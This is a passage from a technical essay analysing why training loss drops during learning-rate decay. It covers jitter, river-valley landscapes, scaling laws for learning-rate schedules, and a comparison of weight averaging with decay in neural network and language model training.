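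Bordelon and Mori's model also shows that a drop in loss during decay doesn't require a second solution. A linear model with squared error has only one minimum, but under a constant learning rate its loss includes a term proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. That term remains however long training continues, until decay removes it. When the task is hard, the best schedule stays at the highest stable rate for most of the run and decays near the end, much like warmup-stable-decay. In *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the optimal schedule for a linear regression problem ended in a sharp decay, though it had no warmup.

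#### Adam's temperature

Adam changes each parameter's temperature by rescaling its step. When noise dominates the gradient, √v settles near σₖ, the standard deviation of the noise for parameter k. Adam then divides the step by about σₖ, so the effective temperature becomes ησₖ/2 instead of ησₖ²/2. A parameter with a hundred times the noise variance of another therefore has only ten times its temperature. To give every parameter the same temperature, the optimizer would have to divide by the variance, the per-parameter rescaling that Mandt and colleagues find best for matching the posterior.

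Adam's temperature also depends on past gradients, through the running average v. For a parameter with noise variance σ², the temperature is ησ²/(2√v). Suppose a burst of large gradients makes v four times as large and the noise then returns to its earlier level. The temperature is now half what it was before the burst, although the learning rate hasn't changed. The loss can fall because the parameter jitters less, then rise again as v shrinks.

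Liu and colleagues avoid this complication by analysing signed gradient descent, which moves every parameter by exactly η and is equivalent to Adam without its running averages of past gradients and their squares. Its excess loss is about 0.31ησ in each direction, close to the 0.25ησ that the simpler argument above gives for Adam. From the slope of 110 in their GPT-2 runs and a measured σ of 7 × 10⁻⁵, they estimate that about 5 million directions contribute, or 4% of the parameters. They interpret these directions as the steep sides of a river valley, a loss landscape with a gently sloping floor.

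This estimate is rough because it leaves out Adam's memory and assumes equal noise in every direction. The formula also gives a flat direction the same excess as a steep one if training lasts long enough, so the 5 million are better understood as the directions that had time to settle.

#### Cooling too quickly

The excess loss takes time to settle after a learning-rate cut because the learning rate also controls how fast the parameters move. After a sudden cut to η′, the gap between the excess loss and its new level shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(2aη′) steps. With η′ = 0.01, this takes 5 steps for a curvature of a = 10 and 5,000 steps for a = 0.01. A short decay therefore lowers the temperature in steep directions but barely changes it in flat ones.

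This explains why the straight line in the GPT-2 experiment failed at low final rates. With a 1,000-step decay, the loss was lowest at a final rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and rose at lower rates. Liu and colleagues found the effect negligible when the decay lasted at least 3,000 steps. Their analysis of a quadratic loss with the same curvature in every direction suggests halving the rate immediately and then lowering it more and more slowly.

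#### Different regions, different temperatures

Comparing regions requires a common temperature, and SGD may not have one. SGD's noise depends on the parameters, so two regions can have different effective temperatures at the same learning rate. The quadratic calculation also does not cover degenerate minima, which are typical in neural networks.

In Hennick and De Baerdemacker's theory, which allows for degeneracy, the temperature within a region depends on its LLC. They trained many small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared how often SGD and a posterior sampler ended in each. Before correction, SGD favoured one cluster much more than the sampler did. After they corrected for the predicted temperatures, the frequencies agreed closely, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions)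 of 0.009.

That is encouraging, but the correction contains a length scale chosen by comparing the theory with SGD's own distribution, and the posterior sampler was approximate. The theory also doesn't explicitly cover Adam. The experiment compares where runs ended up, so it provides no evidence that SGD switches regions when a decaying learning rate lowers the temperature past a critical value.

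### Predicting the drop from the schedule

If a drop during decay comes mainly from the schedule, it should be possible to predict it without knowing anything about the network's solution. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, do this for language models with the formula

L = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − C · S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates so far, also called learning-rate time. The term containing S₁ describes lasting progress. S₂ measures how far the rate has fallen. Each reduction in the rate adds to S₂ gradually, with most of the effect coming over the next one or two thousand steps. The constants L₀, A, C and α come from fitting the formula to completed runs.

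Their main experiment used a model with 594 million parameters outside its embeddings. They fitted two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule, and obtained

L = 2.628 + 0.429 S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 S₂

with an R² above 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They then predicted complete loss curves for 60,000-step runs under schedules they had not used in the fit. The mean error was about 0.2%. One of these schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, although neither of the fitted runs had raised it again after warmup.

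We can use the formula to calculate how much of a drop comes from learning-rate decay. Suppose a run holds the rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for 50,000 steps and then lowers it linearly to zero over the next 10,000.

| Last 10,000 steps | Fall from learning-rate time | Fall from decay | Total fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Linear decay to zero | 0.006 | 0.074 | 0.080 |

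During the decay steps, the loss falls about seven times as far as it would at a constant learning rate, even though the run covers only half as much learning-rate time. A 0.2% error at this loss is about 0.005, much smaller than the predicted effect of the decay.

Tissue and colleagues also found that the loss lags behind the learning rate. When they lowered the rate and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate began to rise. Slow settling along flatter directions would produce this lag. A stage boundary can therefore result from a schedule change made several hundred steps earlier.

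Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, began with an even simpler rule, based on comparing runs with the same learning-rate time. The extra fall in loss was roughly proportional to the reduction in the learning rate, as the effective temperature would suggest. But this rule predicts an immediate drop after an abrupt cut, while the real loss declines more smoothly. In their full formula, the effect of each reduction builds up as training continues and then levels off. After fitting it to at most three runs, they could predict loss curves for schedules not used in the fit.

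A functional scaling law derives a similar result from a model of learning instead of fitting the shape of the curve directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, write the excess loss after k steps as

excess loss ≈ S(tₖ) + Σⱼ K(tₖ − tⱼ) ηⱼ²

where tₖ is learning-rate time. The first term is the error that would remain without noise. In the second, step j adds noise in proportion to ηⱼ², and K describes how much of it remains after further training. For one quadratic direction, the earlier calculation gives K(t) = ½aσ² exp(−2at), and adding up its effects under a constant rate gives ησ²/4 again. A model with many directions of different curvature forgets noise more slowly, following a power law.

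The functional law holds only up to constant factors, so it describes how the loss scales but has no percentage error like Tissue and colleagues' 0.2%. Li and colleagues prove it for a form of linear regression with many features, which, like Bordelon and Mori's model, has no second solution for the network to reach. Both theories still reproduce a late drop in loss under warmup-stable-decay.

If one of these laws accurately predicts a drop from the schedule and a few constants from other runs, the drop alone is not evidence of a phase transition. But a good fit doesn't prove that the network's solution stayed the same. The constant C comes from runs with decay, so if every decay changed the solution in a similar way, C would include the effect of that change. Finding out whether decay changes what the network computes requires evidence beyond the loss curve.

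Small transitions can also be missed. Language model loss is an average over many kinds of text, so a new ability might lower it by only 0.002, which a prediction error of 0.005 would hide. A sudden drop of 0.05 at a constant learning rate would be much harder to attribute to the schedule, because neither learning-rate time nor decay would account for it, though it could still come from the optimizer.

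## Moving along a valley and switching between solutions

Besides jittering, the parameters can move down a gently sloping valley floor, drift along a level one, or pass from one critical point of the loss to another. A loss curve may not show which of these is happening.

| Motion | Loss without the jitter | LLC | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent along a sloping floor | Falls gradually | One region, so one value | None |
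| Drift along a level floor | Stays the same | Can fall | None, when n is large |
| Passage between critical regions | Usually falls, often abruptly | Can rise or fall | Exists if the loss falls and the LLC rises |

### The river valley

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* that the loss of a language model resembles a deep valley with a river at the bottom. The river is a curve along which the gradient always points in the flattest direction, the Hessian eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. All other directions are hillsides. The definition also requires that the hillsides are steeper than the river by a fixed margin, that the river turns slowly, and that the gradient never vanishes nearby. In the simplest example, the loss is ½γx² − y, so the river is the line x = 0 and the loss falls steadily as y grows.

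A river valley contains no critical points because the gradient never vanishes there. The LLC describes a minimum, so a stretch of river has no LLC of its own, although it may lead to a minimum that has one. For example, the loss ½x² + y⁴ has a single minimum, whose LLC is 3/4. Gradient descent soon reaches the line x = 0 and then moves slowly along it, with a loss of roughly 1/(64t²) after learning-rate time t. The loss falls a hundredfold between t = 10 and t = 100 while gradient descent stays in one region.

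Wen and colleagues suggest that language models have such a landscape because predictable text creates the flat directions and unpredictable text the steep ones, which also affects what a model learns during decay. They studied a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and proved that a city's total curvature at the minimum is one minus the sum of its squared name probabilities. If 90% of residents share one name and 10% share another, the curvature is 0.18. With three names at 30%, 40% and 30%, it is 0.66. If everyone had the same name, the model could always lower the loss a little by giving that name a higher probability, so the valley floor would slope down forever.

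### Progress and the hill component

The theorems in the paper split the loss into a river component, which is the height of the valley floor, and a hill component, which exists only because noisy steps keep the parameters above the floor. Progress along the river depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, so a thousand steps at 0.01 carry the parameters about as far as ten thousand steps at 0.001. The hill component is proportional to the current learning rate.

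For a constant rate η and d parameters, Wen and colleagues give a hill component of (d − 1)ησ²/2. That is ησ²/2 per direction, twice the ησ²/4 that direct calculation gives for a quadratic loss. The constant is the same in the last revision of the preprint (December 2024) and in the conference version (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025).

The difference comes from a missing factor of ½ in the proof. Near the river, a displacement y up the hillsides raises the loss by ½yᵀHy, where H is the Hessian, but the proof uses yᵀHy. Elsewhere, the appendix gives the variance of the jitter in a direction of curvature γ as about ησ²/(2γ). Multiplying this by γ/2 gives ησ²/4, so the smaller constant is correct. The hill component is proportional to the learning rate with either constant.

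Their theorem for the decay phase gives an upper bound of (d − 1)ηₖσ²/2, where ηₖ is the rate at step k of the run, and this constant needs no correction. Its schedule halves the rate as the decay begins, before the jitter can shrink. At that moment ηₖ is η/2, so the bound equals (d − 1)ησ²/4, which is the hill component from before the decay.

A numerical example shows how different the two components can be in size. Suppose a valley has 100 steep directions, each with curvature 1 and noise variance 1, and a floor with a slope of 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.01, the hill component is

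100 × 0.01 × 1/4 = 0.25

Each step moves the parameters 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 along the valley floor, which lowers the loss by one millionth. If the learning rate drops to 0.001, the hill component of the loss falls from 0.25 towards 0.025, and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of e every 500 steps. After 2,000 steps, nearly all of the 0.225 difference has gone. At the original rate, moving along the floor would take 225,000 steps to lower the loss by the same amount.

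The next table compares three runs of 100,000 steps that start at the same point on this floor.

| Learning rate | Fall along the floor | Hill component at the end | Loss relative to the starting floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 0.100 | 0.250 | +0.150 |
| 0.001 throughout | 0.010 | 0.025 | +0.015 |
| 0.01, then 0.001 for the last 2,000 steps | 0.098 | 0.029 | −0.069 |

The low-rate run has a much lower loss than the run that stays at 0.01, although it has covered only a tenth of the distance. Its loss would stay lower for 250,000 steps. The run whose learning rate is cut late ends with the lowest loss, and it made almost all of its progress before the loss dropped.

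Nothing in the posterior corresponds to this drop. If the prior for the position along the floor is a standard normal distribution, the posterior for that position is also normal, with the same width and its centre at 0.01n, where n is the number of examples. The centre moves steadily from 10 to 20 as n grows from 1,000 to 2,000, without jumping.

The SGD theorems need strong assumptions. The river must be straight, the noise must be equally strong in every hillside direction and absent along the river, and the learning rate must be small. Even the theorem for gradient descent without noise requires a rate below γ/(2γ²_max), where γ is a lower bound on the hillside curvature and γ_max an upper bound. For hillsides with curvatures from 1 to 100, the limit is 0.00005, while gradient descent on a quadratic with those curvatures is stable up to 0.02. Wen and colleagues think a finer analysis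 could raise their limit. The theorems also don't cover Adam, which they used to train their larger language models.

### The test on GPT-2

To look for the valley in a real network, Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The main run kept a constant learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ after warmup and continued to 25 billion tokens. At 20 billion tokens, they branched off a second run and decayed its learning rate over the next 5 billion. They then measured the loss at points along straight lines in parameter space.

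The loss fell and then rose, like a cross-section of a valley, along the line between the main run's checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. It fell smoothly along the whole line from the 20-billion-token checkpoint to the end of the decayed branch.

Parameters jittering across a valley should produce this dip. If the jitter at two checkpoints is independent, their midpoint has half the jitter variance and therefore half the hill component. The losses in the published plot lie roughly between 3.00 and 3.04, so the dip is at most about 0.04 deep. The hill component would then be at most about 0.08.

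The smooth fall in loss is evidence against decay having taken the network over a barrier into a separate basin, because the straight line would probably have crossed the barrier too, and the loss would have risen. But parameters can also pass between critical points without crossing a barrier, and the loss along the line may then look just as it does in the decay phase.

For example, a model with two weights multiplies its input by w₁w₂ and should multiply it by 1, so its loss is ½(1 − w₁w₂)². The gradient is zero at w₁ = w₂ = 0, a saddle with a loss of 0.5, and at w₁ = w₂ = 1, a solution with a loss of zero. On the straight line between them, w₁ = w₂ = s, and the loss ½(1 − s²)² falls smoothly as s goes from 0 to 1.

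Experiments that restrict updates to certain directions also support the river-valley picture. *AMUSE* (2026), a paper on optimizer design, summarizes such experiments by Song, Ahn and Yun. Training no longer reduced the loss effectively when they kept only the part of each update in the sharpest directions, but it still did when they kept only the rest. This supports the claim that lasting progress happens mainly in the flatter directions, and it doesn't depend on the shape of the loss along a line between two checkpoints. The landscape plots in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* also fit a river valley.

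Wen and colleagues also tested whether progress persists after a decay. In the usual warmup-stable-decay procedure, training resumes from the checkpoint before the decay. They instead continued from the decayed checkpoint and immediately raised the learning rate back to its peak. In the numerical example above, this would restore nearly all of the hill component within about 200 steps and leave the position on the floor unchanged. With models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and the same total compute, their variant did slightly better than the usual procedure after about 200 billion tokens. This would be expected if the decay phase also makes some progress along the river.

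Models with similar losses may be at different positions in the valley. In a further experiment, 0.6-billion-parameter models trained with the cosine schedule and with the new variant had similar losses after 50 billion tokens. When training continued for another 50 billion tokens, the model that had spent longer at a high learning rate did better under both schedules. It may have been further along the river with more jitter left over. The two models may also have been at different places on a valley floor with more than one dimension, a case the theorems don't cover.

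### Passing from one critical point to another

The two-weight model can also show a sudden drop in loss that the schedule doesn't cause. Suppose both weights start at 0.001 and follow the full gradient, without noise, at a constant learning rate of 0.01. The loss takes 545 steps to complete the first tenth of its fall, but has completed nine tenths by step 729. The weights grow exponentially from the start, but at first they are too small to affect the loss much.

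Cutting the learning rate tenfold at step 300 delays the drop. The loss now completes the first tenth of its fall at about step 2,750, because the weights still have to cover the same learning-rate time. In the river valley, the same cut makes the loss fall within a few hundred steps, though it also slows descent along a sloping floor.

When the loss starts falling faster as soon as the learning rate drops, the simplest explanation is that the parameters jitter less. The lower rate could also let them settle into a narrow region that they previously kept bouncing out of. An escape from a saddle or ordinary progress along a river is unlikely to be the cause, because a lower rate should slow both.

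A path between two critical points may follow a steep-sided river valley for most of its length. The theorems could apply along the middle of the path, but not at its ends, where the gradient vanishes. A long plateau in the loss followed by a drop at a constant learning rate is therefore a better candidate for a change of solution than a drop that starts when the learning rate decays.

### Drift along a level floor

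On a level floor, every point has the same loss, but some points may be more degenerate than others. Consider a model with two weights that outputs w₁w₂² and whose target is always zero. Its squared error is

L = w₁² w₂⁴

The loss is zero wherever w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0. At a point on the line w₁ = 0 away from the origin, w₂⁴ is nearly constant, so the loss behaves like w₁² and the LLC is 1/2. On the line w₂ = 0 away from the origin, the loss behaves like w₂⁴ and the LLC is 1/4.

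Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with a loss below δ is 8δ^(1/4) − 4δ^(1/2). The first term dominates for small δ, so the LLC at the origin is 1/4. As the parameters move along the line w₁ = 0 towards the origin, the loss remains zero and the LLC stays at 1/2 until they reach the origin, where it drops to 1/4.

The posterior has no corresponding transition. No region here has a lower loss than another, so there is no trade-off between loss and the LLC, and no critical sample size. Apart from constants, a region around a point with an LLC of 1/4 has n^(1/4) times the posterior weight of a region around a point with an LLC of 1/2, so it has more weight at every large n. This factor is 10 at 10,000 examples and 100 at 100 million.

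The posterior also puts more weight on some points than on others along the line w₁ = 0, even where the LLC is constant. For large n, integrating exp(−n w₁²w₂⁴) over w₁ gives a weight proportional to 1/w₂². The point at w₂ = 0.5 therefore has four times the weight of the point at w₂ = 1, whether there are a thousand examples or a million.

#### How noise causes the drift

Gradient descent stops on a level floor because the gradient is zero. Minibatch SGD also stops if the model fits every example exactly, since each minibatch gradient is then zero too. Researchers therefore often study training with label noise, a random change to the target at every step, which keeps the parameters moving. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed how this noise produces a steady drift. In directions with a restoring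 force, the parameters jitter over a width proportional to √η. This jitter changes the average gradient, and the effect accumulates only in directions where nothing pulls the parameters back.

In the two-weight example, suppose the target is randomly +1 or −1 at each step instead of zero. On the line w₁ = 0, the noise makes w₁ jitter with a variance of about η. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is then positive on average, and its slope pushes w₂ towards zero by about 4η²w₂³ per step. At a learning rate of 0.01, w₂ falls from 1 to 0.5 in about 3,750 steps. At 0.001 it takes about 375,000, because the speed of this drift is proportional to the square of the learning rate, whereas the speed of descent along a sloping floor is proportional to the learning rate itself. Under this approximation, w₂ keeps slowing down and never reaches zero, so the true LLC doesn't change during the run.

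The drift is partly visible in the loss. As w₂ halves, the average loss, measured against the original target of zero, falls from 0.01 to about 0.0006. It falls because the valley's sides become less steep while the jitter in w₁ keeps the same width. The loss on the valley floor stays at zero.

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) gives a general description of such drift using a stochastic differential equation, in which the loss and the covariance of the noise determine where the parameters go. Its analysis holds for about η^(−2) steps, or 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01, which is long enough for the parameters to move a substantial distance along the valley floor. The earlier analysis by Blanc and colleagues holds for about η^(−1.6) steps, or 1,600 at the same learning rate.

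Moving along the valley can greatly improve what a network learns. Li, Wang and Arora studied a linear model with d inputs of which only κ matter, parameterized so that many settings of the weights fit the data. SGD with label noise needs on the order of κ log d examples to learn it, while gradient descent from a large initialization needs on the order of d. For 10,000 inputs of which 10 matter, these are about 92 and 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. So after the training loss has stopped falling, the solution can still change in a way that affects performance on new data, even without a Bayesian transition.

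Label noise lowers the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which is a different quantity from the LLC. With the loss w₁²(1 + w₂²), for example, the noise would drive w₂ to zero and make the valley less steep, but the LLC would be 1/2 everywhere on the valley floor. A fall in curvature while the loss is flat is therefore compatible with drift towards more degenerate solutions but doesn't establish it. In grokking, Cullen and colleagues' LLC estimates fall when training accuracy is already flat, which would fit such a drift, but the estimates don't show that noise caused it.

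### Criticisms and refinements of the river picture

*ScheduleFree+* (2026) argues that convex optimization theory can explain the shape of warmup-stable-decay loss curves without a winding river or rugged hillsides in the loss landscape. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also points to non-smooth convex optimization as a simple model that predicts the curve.

A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so it has no separate basins, but a non-smooth one may have a sharp crease at the bottom. The simplest example is |w|. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent can bounce forever between 0.005 and −0.005, at a loss of 0.005. Lowering the rate to 0.001 lets it settle about ten times closer to zero. Learning-rate decay therefore lowers the loss in this example, even though there is no gradient noise and only one direction.

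*Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* notes that the convex explanation doesn't rely on any property of the particular model. But the theory only gives an upper bound on the loss of a convex function, and the bound's resemblance to a real loss curve doesn't show that a network's landscape is convex. The convex and river-valley accounts also overlap, because the simplest river valley, ½γx² − y, is itself convex. They disagree about whether the landscape bends and twists, but under both, the loss can drop during decay without a switch to a second solution.

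Schedule-Free learning avoids the drop by keeping the learning rate constant after warmup and averaging the parameters over many steps, which cancels much of the jitter. *Through the River* (2025) interprets this as following the river without bouncing. If averaging alone gives a loss close to that of a decayed model, most of the decay drop must have come from reducing jitter.

Momentum seems to change the river-valley picture little. According to *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026), when the river is very flat and turns slowly, momentum helps mainly by allowing a larger learning rate and doesn't directly speed up progress.

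A more serious complication arises when the valley changes width. In the straight-river theorem, the loss is the sum of a floor term and a hillside term, so the hillsides have the same shape everywhere and the jitter can't push the parameters along the river. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) drops this restriction and averages over the fast jitter, treating the learning rate as a temperature. The result is an effective free energy along the river that depends on both the height of the floor and the steepness of the hillsides. If all the hillsides have the same curvature a, and the noise is equally strong in every direction, it is

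effective free energy = height of the floor + hill component × log a

The parameters drift towards lower values of this sum, even when that means moving up the floor. In the earlier example with 100 steep directions, suppose the curvature doubles over a stretch where the floor falls by 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.01, the second term rises by 0.17, which outweighs the fall in the floor, so the parameters drift back up the floor. At 0.001, the second term rises by only 0.017, so they move down it.

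Lowering the learning rate can therefore reverse the direction of travel along the floor, and researchers have conjectured that the valleys of language models do become steeper as the loss falls. The reverse movement would be slow, because the parameters take smaller steps after the decay. With a floor slope of 0.01, they would travel 10 units, which would take more than a million steps at the lower rate. A decay of a few thousand steps would remove most of the hill component long before the parameters had moved far along the floor.

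## Whether decay changes what the model has learned

When the loss drops during decay, the model may have learned nothing new. On one view, it made the progress earlier, at the high learning rate, and decay only removes the jitter that hid it. On another view, a low learning rate lets a network learn things that it can't retain at a high one. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints can test the first view, because it removes the jitter without lowering the rate.

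### Averaging the weights instead of lowering the rate

Suppose a run starts from w₀, makes three updates u₁, u₂ and u₃, and saves a checkpoint after each. The mean of the three checkpoints is

w₀ + u₁ + ⅔u₂ + ⅓u₃

because all three contain the first update and only the last contains the third. A run whose learning rate fell to two thirds and then one third of its peak would end at the same point, if its gradients were the same. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, work out the checkpoint weights that correspond to any falling schedule. Equal weights correspond to a linear decay, as Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2023), in *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate*, had already found. The average of just two checkpoints corresponds to halving the rate between them.

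In practice the gradients differ, because a run at a lower rate visits different points. Sandler and colleagues tested this with ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They branched off short runs with the equivalent schedules, and the accuracy of the averaged weights closely matched that of the branches. But averaging two checkpoints and halving the rate led to different points in parameter space, though these were much closer together than the endpoints of two runs at the same rate on different minibatches. Equal loss therefore doesn't prove that averaging and decay produce the same network. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) reports a similar match in performance for a speech recognition model, and little extra benefit from averaging when the run already decays its learning rate.

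The share of decay's gain that averaging should recover depends on the number of checkpoints and how independent they are. Averaging N independent checkpoints leaves 1/N of the hill component. Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent in flat directions, where the parameters move slowly, so averaging removes less of the jitter there. Spacing the checkpoints further apart makes them more independent, but it also includes older weights that lack the latest progress.

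Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, tried this on a language model with 210 million parameters. Averaging the weights over windows of up to 2,500 steps greatly lowered the loss of a constant-rate run, but the decayed run's loss was still lower. The model may have learned something extra at the low rate, though jitter that the averaging didn't remove would produce the same gap.

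Tian and colleagues report losses for a larger model, which has 16.3 billion parameters and uses 1.4 billion of them for each token. After 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, they split the run into two branches. In one, they decayed the rate over 400 billion tokens. In the other, they kept it constant and averaged checkpoints taken 25 billion tokens apart. The loss was 0.675 for the decayed model and 0.697 for the averaged one.

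If the averaged model combined four checkpoints, the hill component would have to be about 0.09 for leftover jitter to explain this gap of 0.022. That is plausible, since decay accounted for a fall of 0.074 in the earlier example under Tissue and colleagues' formula. If the averaged model combined all sixteen checkpoints from the branch, the hill component would have to be about 0.35. That seems too large, so part of the gap would need another explanation.

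### Jumps in benchmark scores

The averaged model nevertheless did better on benchmarks, with a mean score of 63.95 against 62.67. Tian and colleagues see higher loss with higher scores as a sign of better generalization. But they chose the best checkpoint from each branch by its benchmark average and tried several averaging windows, which could favour the averaged branch.

Averaging checkpoints can substantially raise scores on its own. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), the ByteDance Seed team averaged checkpoints from constant-rate runs and tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The score rose from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion parameters and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion. The models weren't trained between the two measurements, so the improvement can't come from anything learned at a low rate. The team also forked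 the smaller model's run after 1.4 trillion tokens and decayed the rate on one branch. After another 250 billion tokens, the averaged model from the constant-rate branch scored about as well as the decayed one.

A small reduction in jitter can have a large effect on such tests because one wrong token may ruin a program. If a program has 50 tokens and each has a 1% chance of a fatal error, the program works 61% of the time. Halving the error rate raises this to 78%. On a plot of benchmark scores, that increase would look as if the model had suddenly learned a new skill.

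*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that when NVIDIA trained a 120-billion-parameter model, weight averaging raised the mean score on twelve benchmarks by 2 to 4 points while the learning rate was constant. This advantage shrank during the learning-rate decay, which lasted 5 trillion tokens, until the averaged and unaveraged models scored almost the same. One would expect this if averaging and decay removed the same jitter.

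Averaging and decay don't always give matching results, however. In a 30-billion-parameter model, averaging beat decay over stretches of about 500 billion tokens but showed no advantage when the stretches were 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens long. Long decays may have an effect that averaging can't reproduce, or averages over such long stretches may include too many outdated checkpoints.

Benchmark scores don't always follow the loss. Hägele and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model and found that some scores rose when decay began, while others didn't. They also compared two cosine schedules. The mean score was 46.26 when the learning rate ended at 10% of its peak and 45.88 when it ended at zero, although decaying further had lowered the loss in their smaller models. The difference is slight, but it is a reason to measure skills directly rather than infer them from the loss.

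### What a high learning rate cannot hold

Averaging the parameters works when they jitter around a good solution. It can fail when they bounce between two narrow minima separated by a ridge, because the average may lie on the ridge. Decay would let them settle into one of the minima. The second view of decay depends on cases like this, where a low learning rate reaches a solution that averaging would miss.

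Worse results with a constant rate don't by themselves show that decay changes what the model has learned. Naganuma and colleagues compared schedules in short runs on three small tasks, and constant rates did worse than decaying ones on all three, even after tuning. One of the tasks was linear regression, which has only one minimum, so decay could not have helped there by leading to a different one.

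#### Certain and uncertain names

The toy language of cities and names from Wen and colleagues shows how the learning rate η can favour some knowledge over other knowledge. When a city's residents all have one of two names, the model has a score for each name, converts the two scores into probabilities, and updates the scores after seeing each resident. If a fraction p of residents have the first name, the gradient noise and the curvature are both proportional to p(1 − p). These factors cancel, so the difference between the two scores fluctuates with a variance of about η, whatever p is.

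At η = 0.04 the standard deviation is 0.2. When the names are equally common, a typical prediction is 45% or 55% instead of 50%. The same jitter in the scores moves the prediction much less when the name is more certain. If one name belongs to 99% of residents, the prediction typically stays between 98.8% and 99.2%.

A city where everyone has the same name has no such noise. After t residents the loss is about 1/(2ηt), so more learning-rate time means a lower loss. The table shows how far the loss is above its lowest possible value after 10,000 residents of each city. The decaying schedule lowers the rate linearly to zero over the last 2,000 residents.

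| City | Constant rate of 0.04 | With decay |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally common names | 0.0050 | 0.0007 |
| One name | 0.0013 | 0.0014 |

Decay greatly improves the predictions for the uncertain city and slightly slows progress on the certain one.

Wen and colleagues found both effects in a real language model. They generated 1,800 cities with nearly certain names and 1,800 with uncertain ones, wrote the data out as sentences, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them with a constant or decaying learning rate. The more uncertain a city's names were, the more decay tended to help, with a rank correlation of 0.388. For the nearly certain cities, average loss was slightly higher with decay than without. The correlation leaves most of the variation between cities unexplained, and ordinary text is far more complicated than these sentences, but both effects go in the direction the calculation predicts.

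They conclude that the stable phase learns the nearly certain tokens and that the decay phase is better at learning the uncertain ones. In the toy model, whether this counts as new learning depends partly on the definition. A single checkpoint at the high rate may predict 45%, but the scores jitter around the right value, so the average of many checkpoints would predict close to 50%. The toy model's loss is convex, so the model can learn one kind of token before the other without a Bayesian phase transition.

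#### A pattern that waits for decay

An older experiment more strongly supports the idea that a network learns something new at a low rate. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate in Training Neural Networks*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) added a small, memorizable patch to CIFAR-10 images. A network that started at a low learning rate memorized the patch immediately, while one that started at a high rate did so only after the rate fell. The first network relied too much on the patch, which reduced its accuracy on unmodified images.

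If none of the high-rate checkpoints uses the patch, there is little reason to expect their average to use it. That would change if the network's response to the patch merely fluctuated. Wen and colleagues cite work by Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) in which a high learning rate makes a network oscillate on subtle classification rules while it keeps learning more predictable features. Averaging might recover such a rule.

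Low noise alone doesn't determine when a network learns a pattern. The network trained at a high learning rate learned the patch late, even though the patch was a low-noise pattern. In the toy language, however, a high rate is best for the names with the least uncertainty.

#### Robustness to rounding

Some properties of a network, such as its robustness to quantization (rounding the trained weights to fewer bits), depend on the schedule but are weak evidence of what the network has learned. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that higher learning rates led to smaller quantization errors, and that the error depended on more than the rate at any single point. The paper suggests that cosine schedules may produce less robust networks than warmup-stable-decay because their rate becomes very small at the end, regardless of its peak.

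Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how sensitive they are to small changes in their weights. If a network multiplies its input by a · b, it gives the same output at a = b = 1 as at a = 100 and b = 0.01. Adding 0.001 to both weights changes the product by 0.002 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. A change in quantization error during decay would therefore show that the parameters had moved, but not necessarily that the network had learned anything new.

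### New data at the start of decay

Developers often change the training data when they begin to lower the learning rate. Hägele and colleagues, who kept their own mixture fixed, mention MiniCPM and Llama 3 as examples. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a 25-trillion-token run in which the decay and a shift in the mixture towards high-quality sources such as Wikipedia both began at 20 trillion tokens. A jump in skill just after that point could come from the lower rate, the new data or both. Delaying the two changes together would not identify the cause, because the jump would come later in every case.

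New data can raise scores even when the schedule stays the same. NVIDIA reran the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training with synthetic programming problems added, including one set of only 0.2 billion tokens. Scores on three programming benchmarks rose by 1 to 2 points.

Numerical precision is another possible confound. NVIDIA tested a switch to more precise arithmetic 1 trillion tokens before the decay. The loss improved but the benchmark scores showed no lasting gain, and NVIDIA trained the final model without the switch.

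The studies of averaging avoid the data confound to different degrees. Hägele and colleagues didn't change the data, so the rise in some of their scores at the start of decay must have another cause, and the lower learning rate is the obvious candidate. Tian and colleagues gave both branches the same new data but trained them on it at different learning rates. One branch kept a constant rate, while the other's rate decayed along the curve 1 − √x, where x is the fraction of the decay completed. If the rate decayed to zero, the second branch covered only a third as much learning-rate time on the new data as the first.

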